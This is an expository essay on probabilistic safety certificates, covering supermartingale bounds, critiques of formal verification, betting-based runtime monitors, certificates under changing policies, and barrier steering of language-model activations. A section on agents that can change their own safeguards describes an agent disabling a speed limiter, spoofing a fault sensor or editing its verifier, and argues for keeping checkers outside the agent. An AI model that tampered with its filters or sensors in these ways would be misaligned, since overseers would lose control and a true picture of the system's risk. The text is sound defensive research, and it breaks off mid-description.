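If an engineer is unsure which of several models is right, one certificate may work for all of them. The function 2ˣ does not rise on average for any machine whose chance of a new fault is at most 1/3. The 3.2 percent bound therefore holds for all of these machines, even if the chance changes from step to step.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, let the certificate depend on the unknown quantity. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model in which a policy chooses the actions and chance determines the results.) They treat the quantity as an extra part of the state that never changes, so an ordinary certificate for this larger system provides one certificate for each value of the quantity. For the machine, we can use ((1 − p)/p)ˣ − 1, where p is the chance of a new fault.

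| Chance of a new fault, p | Bound from 2ˣ − 1 | Bound from the certificate that depends on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1/3 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The second certificate is tighter, but it assumes that p never changes. If the machine wears out and p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the certificate no longer guarantees the bound of 0.3 percent.

The policy may depend on the unknown quantity too. In one version of Mallik and Žikelić's guarantee, there is a policy that works for each value, but it may be a different policy for each. This is of little use when the value is unknown, unless one policy works for all values. One does in one of their examples, where a point on a line has to travel from about 2 to at least 90. At each step the policy can push the point forwards by up to 0.6, an unknown constant drift adds between 0.25 and 0.5, and a random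 disturbance adds between −0.75 and 0.25. If the policy always pushes by the full 0.6, the point advances by at least 0.1 per step whatever the drift is, so it always arrives.

Their program searches for polynomial certificates automatically. They tested it on random walks of this kind, with one state variable and at most two unknown quantities. Successful searches took up to about five minutes, and others exceeded the 15-minute limit. A model of a power grid would have thousands of variables and many more unknowns.

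### Can anyone build an accurate enough model?

The methods above require the truth to lie within the modelled range. Critics doubt that anyone can ensure this outside simple settings. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

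His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

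In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the related complaint that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also points out that the model has to describe the computer itself accurately. Proofs about neural networks often treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and he considers the conclusions irrelevant if the proof ignores this.

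Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and offered three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is true, but that amount can be large. If an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a fatal error in the model, improving the certificate's bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million makes almost no difference to the total risk. If the engineer instead allows for everything that might happen, the guarantee can last for ever, but there may be no useful action that satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for modelling people has this difficulty, because they suggest a set of possible behaviours for each person, the proof must cover all of them, and people can behave in very many ways.

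Their second reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems the weakest of the three replies. An attacker doesn't need as complete a model as a verifier does, because it needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the verifier has to cover every path to harm.

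The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good point here, since a regulator can challenge a written assumption more easily than an unwritten one. But this supports writing assumptions down, which Hatfield-Dodds also wants to do. It does not show that a proof built on those assumptions is worth producing.

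Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models backed by experiments. Another reader replied that engineers connect these levels with local approximations and measurements, then overbuild to suppress the effects they cannot predict. The 2024 paper concedes that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

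Omohundro's stronger point is that we can design systems to make their safety easy to prove. Nobody has to verify an arbitrary AI if it can act only through devices with simple, provable limits. The 2024 paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These claims need only a small model, and some could hold without a time limit, but they cover much less than "this AI will do no harm". A synthesiser that refuses every pathogen on a list may still make one that is not on it. One commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in another server on the internet, when the proof would need a model of that server too.

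ARIA's 2024 thesis accepted a similar restriction. Dalrymple wanted early applications in fields where scientists already agree on the main mechanisms and can take detailed enough measurements, and where small initial differences don't swamp every prediction. Electricity grids and supply chains were among the candidates. In the online discussion, the example of an ambitious but feasible task was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly altering buildings, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. The script keeps most of human behaviour out of the world model.

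## Can a running system be tested for a broken certificate?

A certificate may not hold for the real system if the world model is wrong, but an engineer can watch for signs of this while the system runs. When there is no noise, a single step that breaks the certificate's condition proves that the certificate does not hold. A supermartingale certificate is harder to refute, because V may rise at any step as long as it does not rise on average. The engineer sees only one of the possible next states at each step, so she has to gather evidence over many steps.

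### Betting against the model

Suppose that in the model of the faulty machine, the chance of a new fault is at most 1/4 per step, and an engineer suspects the true chance is higher. She can test the model by betting imaginary money on new faults, at odds that would be fair if the chance were exactly 1/4. Each coin she bets wins three coins if a new fault appears and is lost otherwise. She starts with one coin and bets 1/15 of her money at every step, so her wealth is multiplied by 1.2 when a new fault appears and by about 0.93 when none does.

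If the model is right, no bet has a positive expected gain, so her wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 coins is then at most 5 percent. If it does reach 20, either the model is wrong or something unlikely under the model has happened. If the true chance of a fault is 0.3, her wealth tends to grow by about 0.6 percent per step and takes about 470 steps on average to reach 20.

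Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this method to Ville's 1939 work. They call a process like her wealth a *test supermartingale*. It starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is a supermartingale if the hypothesis is true. An *e-process*, which is slightly more general, is a non-negative quantity whose average, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 at whatever moment the observer decides to stop. Ville's inequality applies to e-processes too. Statisticians call such methods *anytime-valid* because the observer may look at the data as often as she likes and stop for any reason.

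An ordinary significance test does not allow repeated checks while the system runs. Its 5 percent limit on false alarms assumes that the number of observations is fixed in advance and that the test is done once, at the end. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a conventional test of a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5 percent of runs, compared with 3.1 percent for a betting test.

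*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulations of a survey in which the data were tested after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test gave a false alarm in about 35 percent of runs, and the anytime-valid test in fewer than 5 percent. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that if the number of respondents had no upper limit, the probability that the conventional test would eventually give a false alarm would typically be 1.

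Tests that let you keep looking as data arrive are usually less likely to detect a problem than conventional tests with the same amount of data. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of 0.3 instead of 0. After 100 observations, a conventional test detects the shift 91 percent of the time. The most popular sequential test detects it by then only 79 percent of the time, even though it is given the size of the shift.

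### The same inequality in a certificate and in a test

Safety certificates and betting tests both use Ville's inequality, but the process and the meaning of a crossing differ.

| | Safety certificate | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Supermartingale | V along the system's trajectory | The bettor's wealth |
| Assumption | The world model is right | The certificate's condition holds in the real system |
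| Level | b, the lowest value of V allowed at unsafe states | 1/δ |
| Reaching the level | Necessary for the system to fail | Raises an alarm |
| Bound | Escape probability at most V(start)/b | False-alarm probability at most δ |

The certificate's bound relies on its assumption being true. If the assumption is false, the wealth can grow on average, so the test is useful when the assumption may be false.

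*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that V divided by its starting value is also the wealth of a bettor who follows one particular strategy. With δ = 0.05, this bettor raises an alarm when V reaches 20 times its starting value. For the faulty machine with V = 3ˣ, that level is 60, which V first exceeds at four faults, one step before the machine can break.

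With V = x, the alarm level would be 20 faults, but the machine breaks at five. The alarm level is above the unsafe level because the certificate's bound of 20 percent is higher than δ. An engineer who watches V directly can therefore expect an early warning only if the certificate is fairly tight.

Cao and colleagues propose a more flexible strategy, which bets more when V has been rising recently and nothing when it has been falling. They compared it with the direct method on two simulated systems with invalid certificates, starting each system from 1,000 different states. With the direct method, the alarm rate exceeded 5 percent, the permitted rate of false alarms, for only 18 percent of the starting states in one system and 24 percent in the other. With the flexible strategy, it exceeded 5 percent for 82 and 79 percent of the starting states.

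### Betting on whether V falls as promised

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, describe a monitor that works for many kinds of certificate, including those that require V to fall by a set amount on average. It does not need to know the real system's dynamics, but it does need a limit on how far V can fall in one step. At each step, the monitor does the following:

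1. It chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations.
2. It observes the next state and computes D = V(next state) − V(present state) − l, where l is the average change that the certificate allows. For a required fall, l is negative.
3. It computes the score W = D/B. The number B, fixed before the observation, is large enough that D cannot be below −B, so W is at least −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW.
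5. It raises an alarm if its wealth has reached 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

For the faulty machine, V = x should fall by ½ per step on average, so l = −½. A new fault gives D = 1.5 and a repair gives D = −0.5. With B = ½, the scores are 3 and −1, and a stake of 1/15 reproduces the engineer's bets.

If the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so the monitor's wealth cannot grow on average. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before the condition first fails is at most δ, however long the monitor runs and however it chooses its stakes.

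This bound covers one uninterrupted run of the monitor. If an engineer resets the wealth to 1 for every repair job, each job adds to the total risk of a false alarm. Cao and colleagues suggest allowing a false-alarm probability of δ/2 in the first run, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third and so on, which keeps the total below δ. But with δ = 0.05, the monitor would need a wealth of 20,480 to raise an alarm in the tenth run.

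The choice of stakes strongly affects how soon the monitor detects a real problem, but not the false-alarm guarantee. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the next score: weighting all stored scores equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring scores from states near the present one. They changed the dynamics of three simulated systems and ran each altered version 50 times, for up to 32,768 observations per run. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm for some of these changes.

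| Change to the system | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with 8% less effective heating | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks with bursts of inflow in 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks with bursts of inflow in 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller with 5% weaker feedback | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller with 20% weaker feedback | 50 | 50 | 50 |

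Across all 18 altered versions, the monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8 percent of runs, compared with 29.7 percent for the monitor with equal weights and 28.2 percent for the one that favoured recent scores.

In the building with weaker heating, the certificate's condition failed at only about a quarter of the steps. At the others, V did better than the certificate required, so the average score over a whole run was negative. This gives a bettor who weights all scores equally little reason to bet, but a bettor can learn where betting is profitable by comparing nearby states.

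The linear controller's 5 percent weaker feedback was hard to detect for a different reason. The certificate's condition failed at every step, but by so little that random variation mostly hid the failure. All three monitors missed it in more than half of the runs.

### How long detection can take

Giacobbe and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the delay. Suppose that from some step onwards the scores average at least ε, given everything seen so far, and never exceed 1. Suppose also that one bettor holds an amount ρ of the monitor's money at that step and always stakes ε/2. The monitor then raises an alarm within N observations with probability at least 1 − γ if

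N ≥ (8/ε²) ln(1/(δργ)).

The delay depends on ε² because a small advantage permits only small stakes. With a stake of ε/2, each score W adds at least (ε/2)W − ε²/4 to the logarithm of the bettor's wealth. Since W averages at least ε, the logarithm grows by at least ε²/4 per step on average, which is 0.000025 for ε = 0.01. The bettor starts with one coin, so the logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln 20, or about 3. That takes about 120,000 steps at this rate, and N is larger to allow for bad luck.

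With ε = 0.01, δ = γ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the formula gives 80,000 × ln 400, or about 480,000 observations. A monitor that observes the system once a second would need five and a half days. If ε is ten times as large, 4,800 observations are enough.

The bettor may also have lost money before the violation began. If only 1 percent of the original capital is left, N rises to about 850,000. To limit such losses, Giacobbe and colleagues keep part of the money in reserve and use it to open new betting accounts at regular intervals. Each account then starts with less money, so ρ is below 1 in practice.

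The formula is conservative, since 12 to 19 of the 50 runs with 5 percent weaker feedback produced an alarm within 32,768 observations, even though the linear controller's scores averaged just under 0.01. But no test can detect such a small change quickly and reliably.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit on the average number of observations a test needs when the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. For any test that has a false-alarm probability of at most δ and is certain to detect a real change eventually, the limit is ln(1/δ) divided by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the true distribution is from the closest one that the hypothesis allows. If every score is +1 or −1 and the average is 0.01, the divergence is at most about 0.00005. With δ = 0.05, any such test therefore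 needs at least about 60,000 observations on average.

### Harm before the alarm

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that a real alarm will come before harm. Suppose the faulty machine stays in service, and its chance of a new fault is 0.3 instead of the 0.25 in the model. By Agrawal and colleagues' lower bound, a test with δ = 0.05 needs at least 468 observations on average to detect this. But the machine now lasts only 282 steps on average, so many such machines would break before an alarm. The engineer could pool records from several machines to get an alarm sooner, though perhaps not before the first ones break.

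A system can also fail without an alarm when its certificate is valid, because the certificate allows some failures.

An alarm does not always mean danger. In an example from Giacobbe and colleagues, a robot climbs a hill towards a target, and its certificate requires average progress of at least 0.005 per step. A slope that makes the robot slip more often reduces its average progress to 0.00375 at the steepest point. This violates the certificate and can raise an alarm, but the robot still gets closer to its target on average.

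Cao and colleagues tested whether stopping at an alarm prevents harm. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The certificate was another neural network, which they trained on 20 normal runs per task but did not prove valid. They then introduced faults, such as rotating the movement commands by at least 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without a monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. The table shows how often it still left when the monitor stopped it at the first alarm.

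| Wealth needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 4 to 10 | 27% | 19 of 180 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Falls from about 550 to 10 | 10% | 65 of 180 |

None of the three monitors raised an alarm in 30 runs without a fault. The monitor with the low initial threshold prevented the most exits, but its guarantee is weaker and has a time limit. The 27 percent applies to runs of at most 300 steps, a length the designers had to choose in advance.

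Even this monitor was too slow for some faults. In several runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. Preventing exits that fast requires a safeguard, such as a safety filter, that does not wait for statistical evidence.

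## Does a certificate survive when the policy learns or is replaced?

A certificate can stop holding when the policy changes, even if the world model is exact. The condition on V concerns its average value after the policy acts, which depends on the actions taken. Abate and colleagues therefore define the condition as an expectation under one particular policy.

Suppose the operator of the faulty machine can run it slowly or fast. At slow speed, each step adds a fault with probability 1/4 and removes one with probability 3/4, as before. At fast speed, both probabilities are 1/2. The certificate (3ˣ − 1)/242 proves that a machine that starts with one fault and always runs slowly breaks with probability at most about 0.8 percent. At fast speed, 3ˣ rises by two thirds per step on average, so the certificate proves nothing about a machine that runs fast. A machine that starts with one fault and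 always runs fast breaks with probability 20 percent.

### Certifying actions instead of a policy

One certificate can cover many policies if it specifies which actions are acceptable. Abate contrasts certificates for a finished policy with certificates, such as control barrier functions, that prove only that every state has an acceptable action. For a noisy system, we can permit an action if it does not increase V on average. V is then a supermartingale under any policy that takes only permitted actions, even one that changes at every step or chooses at random. This suits policies that nobody can analyse, including those of AI agents that use tools.

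For the machine, let V be 0, 1/41, 2/41, 5/41, 14/41 and 1 for zero to five faults. In units of 1/41, running fast with one fault takes V to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average is 1, the same as the current value, so both speeds are acceptable. With two faults, the average is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2 at slow speed, which is acceptable, but 3 at fast speed, which is not. Similar calculations rule out running fast with three or four faults. If a policy runs the machine fast only when there is one fault, the machine therefore breaks with probability at most 1/41, or 2.4 percent.

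A safety filter can enforce this rule. Computer scientists call a similar design *shielding*. A shield detects when the system is nearing an unsafe state and switches to a backup policy known to be safe (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, 2024). The shield in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a verified neural network to check whether each proposed action keeps the system in an invariant set.

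*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that simulates a backup manoeuvre from the present state, as the F-16 filter does, instead of computing the invariant set in advance. Unlike the F-16 filter, it uses a learned backup policy. The main policy can be trained with any learning algorithm. The method worked on robots with up to ten state variables.

We can restrict the policy's parameters instead of its actions. *SafeAdapt* (2026) computes a range for each parameter of a neural network such that every network within those ranges is safe on the original task. If the range for one parameter is 0.4 to 0.6 and a learning step moves it to 0.7, the software sets it to 0.6.

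Restrictions like these reduce performance, partly because they block some safe policies. Suppose policy A runs the machine fast only when it has one fault, and policy B only when it has two. Starting from one fault, B breaks the machine with probability 1/43, slightly less than A's 1/41. Yet a filter based on the certificate above never lets B run the machine fast, because it checks each action separately, regardless of whether the policy avoids running the machine fast with one fault.

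Frequent interventions also take computing time. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared shielding with their own method, which changes the policy once. They added three obstacles to a simulated system and ran it 200 times. The shield intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds of computing, compared with 96 seconds for their method. The average reward was 51.3 with the shield and 54.6 without it.

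### Certifying every new policy

An engineer who doesn't want a filter can certify each new policy before it takes over. Suppose 100 policies run in turn, each with a certificate that bounds its risk at 1 percent. The bounds add up to 100 percent, so their sum provides no guarantee. If each bound holds regardless of what happened before, multiplying the chances of survival, as for the heater's relay, guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of surviving all 100 policies.

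The engineer can keep the total risk below a chosen limit d with the same halving allowances as for repeated runs of a monitor: d/2 for the first policy, d/4 for the next, then d/8 and so on. These shrink so quickly that with d = 1 percent, the twentieth policy is allowed a risk of only about one in 100 million. Allowances of d/(n(n + 1)) for the nth policy, which start d/2, d/6, d/12, also add up to d but shrink more slowly. With these, the twentieth policy is allowed about one in 42,000.

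Even so, the machine soon runs out of acceptable policies. With d = 2 percent and halving allowances, the first policy is allowed a risk of up to 1 percent, which the machine can meet by running slowly. The next is allowed at most 0.5 percent, but every policy has a risk of at least 0.8 percent while the machine has one fault.

This method counts the same risk repeatedly. Each certificate covers all future time, although its policy acts only until the next update.

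### The switching rule

We can avoid the repeated counting by comparing the old and new certificates at each update. We scale every certificate so that it is at least 1 at every unsafe state. A new policy may take over only at a state where its certificate is no larger than the old policy's.

To see why this works, keep a running record of the value of whichever certificate belongs to the policy in charge:

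1. Suppose a policy with certificate V acts at state s. The average of V at the next state is at most V(s).
2. At the next state, s′, the policy may stay in charge, in which case the record becomes V(s′). Or a new policy with certificate W may take over, in which case the record becomes W(s′), which the rule requires to be at most V(s′).
3. Either way, the new record is at most V(s′), so its average is at most V(s).

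The record is therefore a non-negative supermartingale, and it must reach 1 for the system to fail. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the system ever fails, under any of the policies, is at most the first certificate's value at the start. This bound holds for any number of updates, even if the choice of when to switch, and to which policy, depends on everything observed so far.

Policies A and B show why the comparison is necessary. For each policy, the table gives the probability that it eventually breaks the machine, which is also the policy's smallest certificate.

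| Faults | Policy A (fast only with one fault) | Policy B (fast only with two faults) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.2% |

If the operator uses A whenever the machine has one fault and B whenever it has two, the machine runs fast in both states. From one fault, its risk is then 1/15, or 6.7 percent, although neither policy alone has a risk above 2.5 percent. The switching rule forbids the change from A to B at two faults, because it would raise the record from 4.9 to 9.3 percent. The rule allows a change from A to B at one fault and from B to A at two. An operator who makes those changes every time always runs the machine slowly.

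The rule can still allow a move to a riskier policy if the engineer starts with a looser bound. Multiplying a certificate by a number above 1 gives another valid certificate with such a bound. If a regulator accepts a risk of 5 percent, the engineer can multiply the slow policy's certificate by about 6, so that the record starts at 5 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Policy A may then take over at one fault, because 2.4 percent is below 5 percent.

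Updates that raise the record can also be acceptable if the engineer limits each rise in advance. The bound on the probability of failure then grows by the sum of these limits. The allowances d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on can therefore cover just the increases rather than each policy's whole risk.

The rule assumes that every certificate is valid. A certificate derived from data may have some chance of being wrong, and that chance needs its own allowance unless one statistical guarantee covers all the certificates.

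### Learning inside a certified region

One statistical guarantee can cover every update if all the certificates depend on the same unknown facts. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a system with no random disturbances but partly unknown dynamics. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model fitted to measurements, predicts the next state for each state and action, with an error margin.

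The method starts with a policy known to be safe in a small region and a Lyapunov function v, which should fall at every step. It accepts an action only if v would fall even in the worst case within the model's error margin. For example, if v is 10 now and the model predicts 8 ± 3 for the next step, the method rejects the action because v might rise to 11. If more data narrow the prediction to 8.5 ± 1, it accepts the action.

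The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. It adjusts the policy and finds the largest region of the form v ≤ c in which the policy takes only accepted actions. This region is invariant.
2. It tries actions with uncertain effects, but only where the next state is sure to lie inside the region.
3. It updates the model. The error margins shrink, so it can accept more actions and the region can grow.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the error margins for every state and action after every update. If they do, every region the algorithm certifies is safe. The total probability of ever certifying an unsafe region is therefore at most δ, however often the policy changes. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics do not change, so it does not cover a machine that wears out.

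Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum. The certified region grew considerably over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the system leave the certified region while it learns, but every plan must lead back to that region, which serves as the terminal set. For a self-driving car, the region might be the middle of the lane at low speed. Koller and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 1 − δ.

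They also tested how far ahead to plan, again with a pendulum. With one-step plans, the controller could explore only just outside the region. Four-step plans gathered the most information. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the controller became too cautious.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) extend the approach in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Each plan must be safe under every model that fits the data, and it must reach a state where a measurement would be informative under at least one of those models. The system never has to return to its starting point. They prove that after a finite number of updates the system has a policy close to the best one it can safely discover. They tested the method on car racing and drone navigation.

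The best policy that a system can discover safely may be worse than the best safe policy. For example, a robot might be able to stop before a ditch or jump over it at full speed, but fall in at any speed in between. A learner that starts slowly and tries only actions it can prove safe may never find the jump. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such disconnected policies from their guarantee.

A more serious problem is that the error margins depend on an upper bound on the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics, and usually nobody knows this bound. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines algorithms that use the same kind of margin to tune a system's settings without trying an unsafe one. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety relies on this bound.

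Engineers often replace the theoretical margin with a simpler one. Berkenkamp's and Koller's teams used twice the model's standard deviation in their pendulum experiments because the theoretical margin was too cautious. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that this gives high confidence at each state separately, not at all states together, which the guarantee for all time requires. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), experiments with randomly generated functions showed that such shortcuts can lead to safety violations, even in fairly easy conditions.

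*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the unknown number from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Any such estimate needs a further assumption, because a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a narrow spike between them.

### Monitoring and repairing neural certificates

If a policy changes too often to re-prove its certificate in full each time, software can instead check the certificate just in the states the system is about to reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do this in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. If a grid takes a trillion points to cover a six-dimensional state space, covering a single path through that space at the same spacing may take only about 100.

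At each observation, one monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, and verifies the certificate there. It does not need access to the policy. If the check fails, it raises an alarm early enough for a fail-safe, such as emergency braking, to act. It has been demonstrated on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. Each check covers only a short time, so the guarantee is indefinite only if the fail-safe works from every state the monitor has approved.

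Monitoring can also provide data for repairs. Without using a world model, Yu and colleagues trained a policy and a barrier function for a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Their monitor recorded states where the drone was unsafe or the barrier function broke one of its conditions, and they retrained both networks on those states. This raised the share of time the drone was safe from 94.0 to 99.1 percent, compared with 96.6 percent when they retrained only on the unsafe states.

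The repaired barrier function met its condition on the rate of change 91 percent of the time, up from 45 percent before the repair. Because it still violated the condition 9 percent of the time, it did not prove safety, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantees about the repaired policy.

The method of Lv and colleagues does restore a proof, for systems with known dynamics and no noise. They consider a certified system whose surroundings change, for example because a new obstacle appears. Instead of starting again, they draw a box around the obstacle and look for a new certificate inside it, in up to three stages:

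1. Keep the policy and recompute only the last layer of the old certificate's neural network, which is again a linear program.
2. If that fails, adjust the policy inside the box as well.
3. If that also fails, retrain both networks inside the box.

The system then changes certificates, and perhaps policies, whenever it enters or leaves the box. For crossings in each direction, Lv and colleagues compare, after suitable scaling, the highest value the new certificate can take just after the crossing with the lowest value the old one can take just before it. This is a version of the switching rule for systems without noise.

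The repair method was tested on four simulated systems, with five obstacles added to each. It succeeded every time, while retraining everything usually failed to finish within two hours. Where full retraining did succeed, the repair was 17 times as fast on average. The average reward fell by 16 percent.

A repair can still be slow. For a pendulum, the first repair took 15 minutes and the next two took under 90 seconds each. During a repair, the system has no valid certificate for the new obstacle, so it needs a safe place to wait.

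### Agents that can change their own safeguards

The switching rule and the safety filter both assume that some part of the system stays fixed. An agent that can write and run code might be able to edit its filter, its verifier or the software that reads its sensors. If it can, the state must include these components, because what happens next depends on whether they still work.

Suppose a speed limiter lets the machine run fast only when it has one fault. With the limiter working, the risk starting from one fault is at most 1/41. With the limiter disabled, the policy might always run fast, and the risk rises to 1/5. If the state includes both the number of faults and whether the limiter works, the certificate V must be at least 1/5 at one fault with the limiter disabled. Disabling the limiter raises V from 1/41 to 1/5, so the filter has to treat disabling it as an action and block it. If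 the state includes only the number of faults, the certificate does not cover this action.

Sensors need the same treatment. If an agent can make the fault counter read "one" when the machine has four faults, the limiter will let it run fast. The state must include both the true and displayed fault counts, and the filter must block any action that could make them differ.

The simplest protection is to run the filter on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach. The proof then depends on the claim that no permitted action can alter the filter. That claim needs a physical or logical justification, like the unplugged cable that kept the machine from restarting.

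A more ambitious idea is to let the agent change anything, including its verifier, if it first proves that the change is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It starts with axioms about its own code, hardware and environment. It can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, but only after proving that making the change now gives a higher expected reward than continuing to search. For a safety guarantee, it would instead have to prove that the escape probability stays below a limit. Either proof is only as reliable as the axioms, which include a world model.

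Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out a further obstacle in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs T to prove in general that any action T proves safe is in fact safe. By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T could prove this statement about the safety of every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which a trustworthy T can't do.

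One reply is to give the successor a weaker formal system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one makes no false claims, so the agent can approve a successor that uses the weaker one. But each generation then has a weaker system than the one before. The simplest version requires the designer to choose the number of generations in advance, which amounts to a time horizon measured in updates.

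Another reply is to give up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. A reasoner that uses it can come to trust its own later probabilities without claiming they are always right. However, this trust is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on earlier mistakes, so it cannot replace a bound on the escape probability.

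For safety certificates, the most practical response is to keep the proof checker outside the agent. Each successor must come with a certificate, and the same fixed checker confirms its one-step condition and the switching rule. Each check covers only one policy and one function, so nobody has to prove that all of the successor's future proofs will be sound. The first bound then covers an unlimited number of successors. The agent cannot replace the checker with a better one on its own authority, so people have to decide whether to trust any new checker.

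## Can a language model's conversations be kept in a safe set?

A fixed checker can verify a certificate only if someone has defined a state, a world model and a safe set. A few lines were enough to define all three for the machine with faults, but researchers have to construct them for a language model in conversation. They have tried this at two levels, using either the numbers inside the model as it writes each word or a numerical summary of the whole dialogue.

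### The state of a conversation

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and the program draws one. For a given model and settings, those probabilities depend only on the text so far, so that text is a complete state while the model is writing a reply. But there are far too many texts to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

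Researchers replace the text with a shorter list of numbers. They can use the model's *activations*, the numbers that one layer computes while processing the latest token. They can also use an *embedding*, a list that a separate network computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Neither list is a complete state. The model also uses stored activations from earlier tokens to choose the next one, and two different conversations can have nearly the same embedding. An incomplete state can invalidate a bound, as it did for the machine whose faults had a hidden common cause. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports that many failures in long conversations come from how the context develops rather than from a weakness to one isolated message.

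The model's state also does not determine what the user will write next, so a guarantee for a whole conversation has to hold either for messages modeled as random or for the worst messages a user could send.

### Steering activations with a barrier

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, turn a classifier of activations into a control barrier function. They prepare it as follows:

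1. They run the language model on harmful requests, and an existing classifier labels each response safe or unsafe.
2. They record the activations at layer 20 for every token of the response. Each token gets the label of the whole response, so even a harmless opening word counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful. This gives about 2.75 million examples per model.
3. They train four small neural networks, b₁ to b₄. All four should be non-negative on safe examples, and at least one should be negative on each unsafe example.
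4. They combine the four into one smooth function, B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb₄)), which is never above the smallest of them. If B is non-negative, all four are.

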